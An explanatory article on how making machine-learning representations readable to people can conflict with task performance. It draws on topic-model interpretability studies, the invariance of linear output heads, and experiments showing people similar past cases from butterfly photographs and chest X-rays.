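# When the representation that is best for people to inspect is not the one that is best for the task

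## What it means for a representation to suit a reader or suit a task

A machine learning system turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation, then computes its answer from that list. Training adjusts the numbers until the answers are correct. Anyone who wants to know how the system reached an answer has to understand the same numbers, and ordinary training does nothing to make this easier. Researchers in several fields have measured how much making a representation good for the task conflicts with making it easy for people to understand. Their results matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because part of that effort relies on people looking inside the systems.

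A scanner can read the barcode on a packet of rice instantly, but a shopper cannot read it at all, so the manufacturer prints digits underneath. According to a guideline from GS1 (2026), the organisation behind the barcode standards, the printed characters are a fall-back for staff when a barcode will not scan. They differ slightly from what the bars encode. They leave out control characters that the scanner needs, and on some barcodes they include parentheses that the bars do not encode, or an "01" that is only implied by the type of barcode.

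### Encoders, features and distances

A neural network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, for example, receives each photograph as pixel values and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers these layers produce for a given photograph are called activations. The representation is made up of these activations, usually those of one chosen layer, and the layers up to that point form the encoder. The output head turns the representation into an answer. It often just multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares this weighted sum with a threshold.

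If the list holds 512 numbers, the representation has 512 dimensions, and we can picture each photograph as a point in a space with 512 axes. A representation used as a position in this way is called an embedding. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis, as on a map. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two points from the origin and ignores their distances from it. The closest point to a given one is its nearest neighbour, and software that shows a doctor "similar past cases" is usually showing nearest neighbours.

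A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as spots on the cap. Sometimes a single dimension encodes it, but more often it corresponds to a direction across many dimensions, so it can't be read from any single number. To test whether a representation encodes a feature, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear probe, a simple weighted-sum classifier, on the representation. They also use probes to measure how well a representation serves a downstream task, meaning a later use other than the one it was trained on. A high probe score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it or that a person looking at the numbers would notice it.

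### Two losses and a frontier

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is small when the model does what its makers want. Suiting the task and suiting the reader give two losses on the same representation. The task loss is high when the answers are wrong; the inspection loss is high when people, or some stand-in for people, would find the representation hard to read. The simplest way to pursue both is to mix them:

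L = λ·L_task + (1−λ)·L_inspect, with λ between 0 and 1.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained image classifiers on a mixture of this form. Their task loss is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. Their inspection loss comes from triplet judgments, in which a person decides which of two images is more like a reference image. For each judgment the loss is max(d⁺ − d⁻ + 1, 0), where d⁺ is the network's distance from the reference to the image the person chose and d⁻ is its distance from the reference to the image they rejected. If the chosen image is at distance 2 and the rejected one at 5, the loss is 0; if the distances are swapped, the loss is 4. Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 gives a model of human similarity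 judgments that has learned no labels. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with λ = 0.5.

Every trained model then has two scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends comparing whole frontiers because someone who reports only one setting per method may have picked a flattering one.

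Accuracy need not fall evenly as a model becomes easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measured this trade-off by varying a single setting. Their model predicts a yes-or-no label for a row of a table, such as a patient's record, as a weighted average of the labels of earlier rows, so a person can look up the cases behind each prediction. This gets harder as more cases carry weight. Miftachov and colleagues count those cases with the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), which equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally, and divide by the number of cases on file. Averaged over 55 datasets, a comparable network with an opaque output head got 82.91 percent of labels right. The version that averages over nearest neighbours got 82.79 percent when it spread its weight over about 12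 percent of the cases on file, and 81.28 percent when it used five cases per prediction. Almost all the loss in accuracy came from narrowing to five cases. But 12 percent of ten thousand records is still some 1,200, which nobody will read, so that narrowing is what makes the prediction practical to inspect.

In the same experiments, a variant that encodes new and old rows differently was both less accurate and less readable than the version that encodes them alike. Its accuracy was 82.52 percent, and its weight was spread over nearly 17 percent of the file. Someone who started from that variant could have improved both readability and accuracy, but this would show only that the variant was off the frontier, not that the two never conflict.

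Sweeping λ from 0 to 1 traces the frontier for convex problems, where averaging two solutions never gives a loss above the average of their losses, as *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) explains. Neural networks are not convex. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that weighted sums reach only the convex part of a frontier, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that they can miss balanced solutions even in two-layer linear networks. Suppose three models have task and inspection losses of (1, 5), (5, 1) and (3.5, 3.5). None dominates another. At λ = 0.5 their mixed losses are 3, 3 and 3.5. At any other λ, one of the first two has a mixed loss below 3 while the third stays at 3.5, so the sweep never selects the balanced model, and finding only extremes does not show that no compromise exists.

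### Costly, free or unrelated

Making a representation more readable may reduce performance, as it does when Miftachov and colleagues cut the number of cases to five. But if many representations serve the task equally well and some are easier to read, one can choose a readable one without losing performance. Or the two may be unrelated across models, so that a model's performance does not predict its readability. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, report this last pattern for six vision models, whose accuracy on three tasks had no significant correlation with how well people understood their features. Because the study compared finished models, it does not show what would happen to any one of them if its makers trained it to be readable. With only six models, it could also have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

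That readability can come free is less obvious, but for a linear output head the proof takes one line. Write h for the representation and W for the weights, so that the scores are Wh. Now take any invertible matrix A, that is, any combination of stretching, rotating and shearing that one can undo. Replace h by Ah, and replace W by WA⁻¹. Then

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh.

Every input keeps the same score, but the distances between inputs can change. Suppose the current case is at the origin, with two past cases q and p nearby, and A stretches the first axis tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth, which changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10).

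| | q | p |
|---|---|---|
| Position before | (1, 0) | (0.1, 2) |
| Distance from the origin before | 1 | 2.002 |
| Score with weights (1, 1) | 1 | 2.1 |
| Position after | (10, 0) | (1, 0.2) |
| Distance from the origin after | 10 | 1.02 |
| Score with weights (0.1, 10) | 1 | 2.1 |

The nearest neighbour is q before the change and p after it. If people find q more similar, the original coordinates suit them and the stretched ones mislead them. Yet no test of the model's answers could distinguish the two sets of coordinates. Neither could a linear probe, because it is a weighted sum and its weights can compensate for the change in the same way.

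Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on two trained networks by inserting stretches that left every prediction unchanged. In a small network for handwritten digits, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the stretch had an average overlap of 0.72. Cain describes this as 28 percent of neighbours changing, but the overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so each list lost closer to two in ten. In a network for small colour photographs, stretching some directions 20 times as much as others gave 37 percent of images a new closest neighbour. A pure rotation changed no neighbours. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotation combined with uniform scaling never changes neighbours chosen by cosine similarity.

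*QuaRot* (2024) describes how engineers can rotate the activations between a large language model's transformer blocks without changing the output, by adjusting the weights to match. Activations that were close together stay close, but the meaning of each coordinate changes, so anyone reading the network one coordinate at a time has to interpret it again after every rotation. In practice, training does favour some coordinates over others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), citing earlier work, attributes this to how Adam, a common training algorithm, updates the weights.

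The argument applies only to a finished model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the same identity for layers inside a network, but adds that training is sensitive to linear changes that stretch the representation, even where the final function is not. Networks trained from different random starts also end up with similar distances between examples, and those distances are useful for other tasks. So the coordinates that training produces are not arbitrary, although the output head would work with others. A linear change also cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded. If the encoder has sent two mushrooms to the same point because they are equally poisonous, they will share a point whatever A is, however different they look. Making that difference visible requires changing the encoder, which could make the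 model worse at its task.

### Measuring how well people can read a representation

Inspectability has no single unit. Researchers put a number on it in at least these ways:

- People see a group of words that a model has put together, plus one that does not belong, and try to spot the intruder.
- People study images on which a feature fires, meaning that it takes a high value, and then click on the place in a new image where they expect it to fire.
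- People name a feature in their own words, and researchers check whether the description fits the images and whether different people agree.
- People give triplet judgments, which researchers compare with the model's distances.
- People move sliders, one for each dimension, until the model's output matches a target.
- Researchers count the parts someone would have to trace, such as past cases or the connections in a circuit (the piece of a network that produces one behaviour). This needs no people, and assumes that small things are easier to follow.
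- A person or a weaker model checks a written solution and tries to catch its errors.

A claim that making a representation more readable lowers accuracy by some number of points means little unless we know how readability was tested, because different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared two models knowing in advance which one should be easier to understand. Both models produced curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave. The first model had five sliders, one for each quantity that generates such a curve, such as the slope of the line or the height of the wave. The second was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and each of its sliders changed several of these quantities at once. People who moved the sliders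 to match a target curve succeeded 83 percent of the time with the first model and 34 percent with the autoencoder. Other people, who looked at sample curves and guessed whether a hidden slider was set to low, medium or high, were right 65 percent of the time with the first model and 81 percent with the autoencoder.

Volunteers who thought aloud explained the reversal. They had been matching pictures without trying to understand the sliders. The tangled model's samples varied little at a given setting, which made matching easy. With the clear model, an unshifted wave looks just like one shifted by a full cycle, even though the slider is at opposite ends for the two. Only fifteen people took each version, and the reversal falls short of the very strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set. Even so, the guessing quiz did not reveal a difference that was easy to detect with the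 slider test.

Colin and colleagues found a similar leak in an older test for vision models, in which people see images that activate a feature strongly and weakly and then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. People should then have scored 50 percent, the rate for guessing, but they scored 60.0 percent on the features of one image classifier, ResNet-50, and 53.6 percent on those of another, ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the feature did not respond to. Earlier research had put ResNet-50 ahead by 83 percent to 80, but when each model is measured from its own baseline in this test, ViT-B/32 leads by 27 points to 23.

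How sure people feel is a poor guide to how well a representation suits them. Of the six models that Colin and colleagues compared, the one whose features people named most confidently came last when people had to click where a feature fires. The clicking and naming tests agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84 between clicking scores and the fit of the descriptions, so careful tests can agree even when they involve quite different tasks.

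### Two designs

Engineers can give people something to inspect in two ways. With a shared representation, people inspect the same numbers the model uses to compute its output. Liu and colleagues chose this design because similar-looking examples picked by a second model would be "persuasion rather than justification". The other way is to add a separate inspection head, which reads the model's representation and produces a report on it for people. The model does not use this head to compute its output, and the head leaves the representation as training made it.

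## Topic models that predict text better and read worse

Topic models are a shared representation, and an unusually readable one. Someone with ten thousand newspaper articles and no time to read them can fit a topic model, which yields a set of themes and an estimate of how much of each theme every article contains. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. People read it as a short list of its most probable words, such as *artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting*. Each document is a mixture of topics, so the model represents document d by one proportion θ per topic, and the proportions add up to 1. From these it computes the probability of a word w:

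P(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) · β(k,w)

Here β(k,w) is the probability of word w in topic k. If an article is 70 percent art and 30 percent property, and *gallery* has probability 0.02 in the art topic and 0.001 in the property topic, its probability in the article is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143.

A topic model learns its topics from the training documents by adjusting both sets of numbers to make those documents probable. Researchers usually scored the fitted model by held-out likelihood, the average log probability of the words in documents kept out of training, so the task was predicting text. Most assumed that a model that predicted text well would also have meaningful topics.

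### Spotting the intruder

Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested the assumption on people. They fitted three kinds of model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and, separately, to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models differ in what they assume about the proportions of topics in a document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) assumes nothing and fits each document's proportions separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) draws them from a distribution under which topics vary almost independently. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to appear together, as courts and crime do in a newspaper.

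In the word intrusion task, people see the five most probable words of a topic, shuffled together with one word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They pick the word that does not belong. With *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* nearly everyone picks *apple*. With *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* people can only guess. The score of topic k is its model precision, the share of the S people who find the true intruder:

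MPₖ = (1/S) · Σₛ 1(person s picks the true intruder)

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One *New York Times* topic consisted of *committee, legislation, proposal, republican* and *taxis*, and 87.5 percent of people picked *taxis*, a word the model itself had included in the topic.

Topic intrusion tests the proportions. People see a document's title and first sentences along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics and the fourth is an improbable one chosen at random. If j* is the true intruder and jₛ the topic that person s picks, the topic log odds for document d are

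TLO(d) = (1/S) · Σₛ [log θ(d,j*) − log θ(d,jₛ)]

A correct pick adds zero to the score, and a wrong pick subtracts more if the model gave the picked topic a larger share of the document, so the best possible score is zero. If the intruder has weight 0.01, and six of eight people find it while two pick a topic with weight 0.2, the score is 2 × log(0.01/0.2) / 8, or about −0.75. Chang and colleagues gave each task to eight crowd workers. An article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly.

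They also measured the held-out likelihood of every model, on a fifth of the documents:

| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.3214 | −7.3335 | −7.3384 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.2761 | −7.2647 | −7.2834 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.2477 | −7.2467 | −7.2382 |
| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.5257 | −7.5332 | −7.5378 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.4629 | −7.4385 | −7.4748 |
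| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.4266 | −7.3872 | −7.4355 |

CTM has the best likelihood in only three of the six rows. Its reputation as the best predictor rests more on a second measure, the average position of a document's actual words when the model ranks the whole vocabulary, where it led in five of six. The differences in likelihood are also small. If the logarithms are natural, CTM's largest lead over LDA, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, amounts to about 4 percent more probability for a typical word. On the *New York Times* with 150 topics, the lead is a tenth of a percent. Increasing the number of topics from 50 to 150 made a bigger difference, raising a typical word's probability by between 8 and 16 percent depending on the model and the collection.

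The models ranked differently when people were tested on their topics. LDA did best in most cases of word intrusion and CTM did worst. LDA and pLSI also generally beat CTM in topic intrusion. Chang and colleagues plotted average precision against likelihood and drew a regression line for each kind of model. For word intrusion the lines sloped down, meaning that people found the intruder less often in models that predicted better. Each line is based on only three models per collection, one for each number of topics, so its direction is more trustworthy than its steepness. For topic intrusion only CTM showed this decline, and the scores of LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics.

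### Is the test unfair to the correlated model?

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models with more topics have finer topics, which improve prediction but make less sense to people. The other is that the test may make CTM's topics look worse than they are, because an intruder is a probable word from another topic and CTM finds related topics. If *prisoner* appears among *judge, trial* and *lawyer*, people may miss it even though nothing is wrong with the topic.

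In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) took the same topics, removed the intruders, and asked crowd workers to rate on a three-point scale how well the words belonged together. Averaged over each model's topics, these ratings correlated with word intrusion scores at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the news. If hard intruders had produced the whole ranking of models, the ratings should not have matched it so closely, though the intruders may still have put CTM at some disadvantage. The objection is stronger for single topics, where the correlation was only about 0.65. Workers thought *census, ethnic, female, male, population* an excellent topic, yet only a quarter of people found its intruder, *village*.

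A more recent experiment also supports this. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran word intrusion tests on six kinds of topic model, excluding CTM, and measured how similar each intruder was to the topic's own words. More similar intruders were harder to find, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and correcting for similarity did not change the ranking of the six models.

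Topic log odds may be the less fair of the two measures. In the example above, if the intruder had weight 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same two mistakes would give a score of −1.9 instead of −0.75. Chang and colleagues smoothed pLSI's proportions, and the prior they chose for LDA has a similar effect, so neither model can give a topic a weight very close to zero, but CTM can. Some of CTM's deficit could therefore come from more extreme weights rather than worse assignments. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) describes a rerun of topic intrusion that also counted how many people found the intruding topic, which removes this problem. LDA did better than four other models on news articles.

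Word intrusion measures whether the words in a list belong together, which is not enough to show that finer topics are less useful to people. A historian tracing one narrow dispute may need a model with 150 topics to get a single topic about it.

### Scores that stand in for readers

Paying people to look for intruders is slow, so researchers wanted a formula that would predict their answers. The one that caught on, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), scores a pair of words by how much more often they occur near each other than chance would have it:

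NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v,w) / (P(v)·P(w))] / −log P(v,w)

The probabilities come from counting words in short stretches of a large reference text. If two words each occur in 1 percent of stretches and together in 0.5 percent, their NPMI is log 50 / −log 0.005, or 0.74. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of the scores for all pairs of its top words. Lau and colleagues found that a model's average NPMI correlated with its average human rating at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news when the reference text came from the same source as the topics. These correlations seemed high enough for NPMI to replace human raters.

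For *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Hoyle and colleagues then tuned LDA and two neural models for the highest possible NPMI and had at least fifteen people judge each topic. By their calculation, the eight people per topic that Chang and colleagues used were too few to detect differences of the usual size reliably. One of the neural models, D-VAE, had clearly the highest NPMI. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated LDA's topics higher. For single topics, NPMI computed from a large reference text correlated with people's scores at only 0.27 to 0.48. In simulated comparisons between two sets of topics, 31 to 48 percent of the significant differences in NPMI were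 not matched by differences in people's judgments. For the best automatic score, the figure was still about a fifth.

Part of the reason is that rare words that always occur together score very high. A topic made of stock-market abbreviations (*inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr*) had an NPMI of 0.56 and an average rating of 1.6 out of 3, whereas *medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients* had an NPMI of 0.13 and an average rating of 2.8. Raters knew most of the words in over 90 percent of cases for LDA but in only 70 percent for D-VAE. An accountant might find the abbreviations clear, so this isn't simply a fault in D-VAE. But the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models when raters who didn't know the words were left out.

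Prouteau and colleagues tested readers who did know the field and found a starker mismatch. Philosophy students judged topics drawn from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Top2Vec, a model that groups documents by their embeddings, scored highest on a coherence measure related to NPMI but worst on word intrusion, at 69 percent. BERTopic, which also groups embeddings but picks its topic words by frequency, had the second-lowest coherence and the best intrusion score, 90 percent. With five students per task, the margins of error are wide. Top2Vec also came first on another test, in which students decided whether eight words came from one topic or two, so its topics were easy to tell apart even though the words within each topic did not fit together well.

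A coherence score can also conflict with performance on a downstream task. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) saved topic models at several points in training and chose the best version either by NPMI, a coherence score, or by how accurately a classifier could label documents from their topic proportions. The two criteria ranked the models inconsistently.

### Language models as judges and as writers of topics

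Having a large language model judge topics is cheaper than having people do it, and may match readers' judgments better than counting words does. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same topics that Hoyle and colleagues had shown to people. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for NPMI. The ceiling was 0.65, based on how well people agree with one another. On word intrusion, ChatGPT found 72 percent of intruders and people found 71 percent, but often in different topics, and ChatGPT predicted people's scores on this task no better than NPMI did.

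*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) tests topics in a way closer to how readers use them. People read a topic's keywords and seven of its documents, write a label for it, and then judge how well other documents fit the label. A model scores higher the more these judgments agree with the topic proportions it assigned to those documents. On Wikipedia articles, LDA, by then more than twenty years old, beat two newer models, including BERTopic. NPMI had essentially no correlation with this measure (between −0.18 and 0.01). The best language models judged individual documents about as reliably as an additional human annotator would. Their rankings of whole topics agreed only loosely with people's, though a single person's rankings did no better.

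*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) builds topics from features inside a language model, each with a short description in plain English. GPT-4.1 judged which of two models' topics better described a document. These topics came first in 14 of 16 comparisons, and GPT-4.1's scores agreed well with those of 68 people (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95). On summaries of US Congress bills, however, plain word lists beat the lists of descriptions because the keywords were more specific.

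Overly general topics were a bigger problem in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 120 people answered questions about a collection of documents before and after exploring it with one of four tools. Users preferred topics written as descriptions to word lists. But for two thousand science-fiction summaries with sixteen underlying themes, one tool, TopicGPT, produced a single main topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. That main topic is easy to read but does little to distinguish one story from another. On a scale where 1 means that a tool's grouping of the documents matches the true themes perfectly, TopicGPT scored 0.18 and LDA scored 0.56. Every tool helped people give better answers, and by automatic measures the differences between tools were mostly not significant.

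### Choosing what people read by a number

In all six combinations of model and collection that Chang and colleagues tried, likelihood rose with the number of topics. Anyone choosing the number by likelihood would have picked 150 topics every time, and those topics, on the whole, made less sense to readers. That choice is right for predicting text but poor for browsing an archive, where readers would notice the word *taxis* in a topic about legislators but not a few percent more probability per word.

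This doesn't prove that making topics more readable lowers likelihood. No one had trained these models to be readable, and with gaps in likelihood this small, there may well be topics that read as well as LDA's and predict as well as CTM's. Scoring how well the word lists read, instead of measuring likelihood, doesn't help much either. When Stammbach and colleagues fitted LDA to congressional bills with different numbers of topics, ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists favoured 100 topics, but the model with 20 topics came closest to grouping the bills as people had categorised them. When ChatGPT labelled the documents in each topic instead of rating the words, its results also favoured 20 topics.

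## Showing people similar past cases: butterflies and chest X-rays

Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers partly on people's judgments, whereas nobody had trained those topic models to suit readers. They then measured whether the classifiers helped people make decisions. They studied case-based decision support, in which a system shows a person labelled past examples that resemble a new case. A doctor unsure about a chest X-ray might see the most similar X-ray from a patient with pneumonia and the most similar one from a patient without it. The system finds these by looking up the new X-ray's nearest neighbours in its representation of the images.

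People seem to find such examples useful. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 radiologists said that examples of similar cases help their decisions most of the time, and 18 said sometimes. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which lay people classified table rows and short texts with advice from an AI. Nearest-neighbour examples were the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance.

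An ordinary classifier may still choose poor examples. It is trained to separate butterflies from moths, and it can do this perfectly even if how close it places two butterflies has little to do with how alike they look. The nearest neighbour of a peacock butterfly, with its large bright eyespots, might then be a plain brown ringlet.

### Training on labels and on human similarity

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with three settings of λ in their mixed loss. The classification-only model (λ = 1) learned from labels, the triplets-only model (λ = 0) from people's triplet judgments, and the combined model (λ = 0.5) from both. The classification part of the loss is the cross-entropy, which is 0.11 for an image if the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. The triplet part is the triplet margin loss, max(d⁺ − d⁻ + 1, 0).

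The 1 in this formula is the margin. Without it, the network could bring the triplet loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point, because all distances would then be zero. With the margin, that solution gives a loss of 1 per triplet. Once the chosen image is at least 1 closer to the reference than the rejected image is, the triplet adds nothing to the loss, so the network can arrange the images in any way that helps classification as long as it keeps that gap.

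### Invented insects and simulated people

The first test used drawings of two invented insect species, with a computer program in place of people. The insects vary in head size, body size, tail length and texture, but only head and body size determine the species. The program measures similarity as a weighted distance over the four features. Liu and colleagues changed the weights to control how well this measure suited the task. When the program predicts an insect's species from the most similar insect, it does no better than chance if it uses only tail length and texture, and it is always right if it weights all four features equally.

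Like the classification-only model, the combined model classified every test insect correctly, though an appendix table gives 99.5 percent. It also predicted 96.8 percent of the simulated person's triplet judgments, compared with 97.3 percent for the triplets-only model and 67.3 percent for the classification-only model. Setting λ to 0.2 or 0.8 barely changed either score, so there was little trade-off between the two goals.

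Liu and colleagues then tested whether the examples helped. A simulated person saw the nearest insect of each species and gave the label of the one that looked more similar. The columns below give the percentage of correct answers for simulated people whose own sense of similarity identifies the species 50, 83, 92 or 100 percent of the time.

| Representation used to choose the examples | 50% | 83% | 92% | 100% |
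|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification-only | 75.3 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 92.9 |
| Triplets-only | 56.8 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Combined, all triplets | 60.3 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Combined, conflicting triplets removed | 75.9 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 100 |

Matching human similarity judgments was not enough to make a model's examples more helpful. Unless the simulated person's perception suited the task perfectly, the triplets-only model and the combined model trained on all the triplets both chose less helpful examples than the classification-only model. The combined model did better than the classification-only model only after Liu and colleagues removed the triplets in which the simulated person had preferred a candidate of the wrong species to one of the right species.

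The triplets that remain after this filter carry information about the labels, which might explain the gain. Liu and colleagues checked this with the simulated person in the 92 percent column. They made artificial triplets from the labels alone, treating any insect of the same species as more similar than any insect of a different species. A combined model trained on these gave only 72.3 percent correct answers, worse than the classification-only model. They also tried real triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same species, which carry no information about the labels, and got 96.0 percent. So the benefit came from the simulated person's perception.

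### Tests with people

For the experiments with people, Liu and colleagues used 200 photographs of two butterfly and two moth species, and 3,166 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. Eighty crowd workers made 4,000 triplet judgments about the insects, and another hundred made 2,000 about the X-rays. The classification-only models correctly classified 97.5 percent of test photographs and 97.3 percent of test X-rays. The combined model they chose for the insects also scored 97.5 percent. On X-rays, different versions of the combined model scored 95.4 to 97.1 percent, so learning from the triplets lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

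New participants then classified the test images. With each image they saw one example from each class, but not the model's prediction. In neutral selection, each example was the one in its class nearest to the test image. In persuasive selection, the example from the predicted class was the nearest in its class, and the example from the other class was the farthest.

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths, % correct | Chest X-rays, % correct |
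|---|---|---|
| Neutral, combined model | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Neutral, classification-only model | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Random example from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Persuasive, combined model | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Persuasive, classification-only model | 79.5 | 77.0 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 17.8 and 13.2 percent, which are the percentage-point gains from using the combined model's neutral examples instead of random ones. Compared with the classification-only model's neutral examples, the gains are 34.8 and 15.3 points. Although the classification-only models were about 97 percent accurate, their neutral examples were no better than random ones on X-rays and much worse on insects. Liu and colleagues did not test people without any examples, so the random examples may have helped or hurt.

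### How solid is the gain?

The large gain on insects is hard to reconcile with other results from the same study. In a direct comparison, 30 people saw two examples from the predicted class, one chosen by each model, and said which looked more like the test image. They preferred the combined model's example 53.2 percent of the time, which was only just significantly more than half. On X-rays the figure was 51.6 percent, which was not significant. If the two models' examples from the predicted class looked about equally similar to the test image, most of the rise from 60.5 to 95.3 percent probably came from the examples of the other class, which people did not compare directly. Liu and colleagues had also run a simulation with the triplets-only model in place of people. It answered 87.5 percent correctly with either model's examples, so the simulation predicted no gain.

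Thirty people judged the same forty insect photographs, so their results are weak evidence of how the method would do on other photographs. Liu and colleagues also tested people on only one trained model of each kind. After simulations, they chose a combined model with 50 dimensions and a classification-only model with 512, so the two differed in size as well as training. The X-ray result is in the same direction and comes from a larger collection, which makes some benefit plausible, but a gain of 35 points may not recur elsewhere.

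It is also unclear how much the combined model learned about how people perceive X-rays. In the appendix table, it predicts 56 to 60 percent of held-out triplet judgments, depending on the version, while the classification-only model predicts 57 to 59 percent. The accompanying text gives a best score of 72.2 percent, a discrepancy the paper does not explain. If the table is right, something other than a closer match to human similarity judgments may have improved people's decisions.

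On insects, the combined model clearly learned human similarity, but Liu and colleagues gave people a version that predicted it less accurately than the best one. About 16 percent of the insect triplets and 21 percent of the X-ray triplets conflicted with the labels. Removing them from the insect data lowered the combined model's score on held-out judgments from 76.2 to 70.7 percent, but they still chose the filtered version because it balanced similarity with help in making decisions. This seems sensible for lay people, who may find a diseased lung and a healthy one similar because they don't know where to look. With experts, the same filter could discard useful disagreement, for example when a radiologist notices that an X-ray has the wrong label.

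Both tasks had only two classes, so one example from each fitted easily on a screen. A doctor choosing among thirty diagnoses could not compare one example of each as quickly, and a system that showed only a few would influence the decision by leaving out the others.

### Persuasion and justification

A simpler design would keep the classifier unchanged and use the triplets-only model to find similar examples. Liu and colleagues reject this because the examples would not be faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier has learned to predict pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A separate similarity model would still find a pneumonia X-ray with similar lungs, and a doctor might accept it as grounds for a prediction that was based only on the marker. With a shared representation, the nearest neighbour might have the same marker but very different lungs, and the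 doctor might notice the problem.

Sharing a representation makes this kind of mistake less likely but does not rule it out. The combined model computes its answer with a small network on top of the representation, not from the neighbours. Stretching the representation and adjusting that network to compensate would therefore change the neighbours without changing any answer. The model could also encode the label along one direction and visual likeness along all the others. Its neighbours would then depend mostly on likeness and its answer only on the label direction, almost as if there were two separate models. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. Miftachov and colleagues' model avoids the problem because the past cases with the most weight produce its answer.

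Even faithful neighbours can mislead people if the system selects them to make people agree with it. Persuasive selection gave the highest accuracy in the experiments because the classifiers were nearly always right. On insects, people reached 97.8 percent, almost exactly the classifier's own accuracy. In the simulation, even the simulated person who noticed only tails and textures reached 100 percent when persuasive selection was used with the combined model. But if a classifier were right only 70 percent of the time and people followed its examples 98 percent of the time, they would be right about 69 percent of the time, however good their own judgment was. Liu and colleagues used persuasive selection only to test the representations and do not recommend it in practice.

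Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat human accuracy as the only goal. If it were, persuasive selection would be the better design in their experiments. The argument against this design is that people should be able to catch the classifier's mistakes. By contrast, *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* describes a method that optimises what people see for the quality of their decisions, by including a model of human decision-making in the training.

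Persuasive explanations can weaken that ability. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they read written explanations with them, but much of the increase came on questions where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

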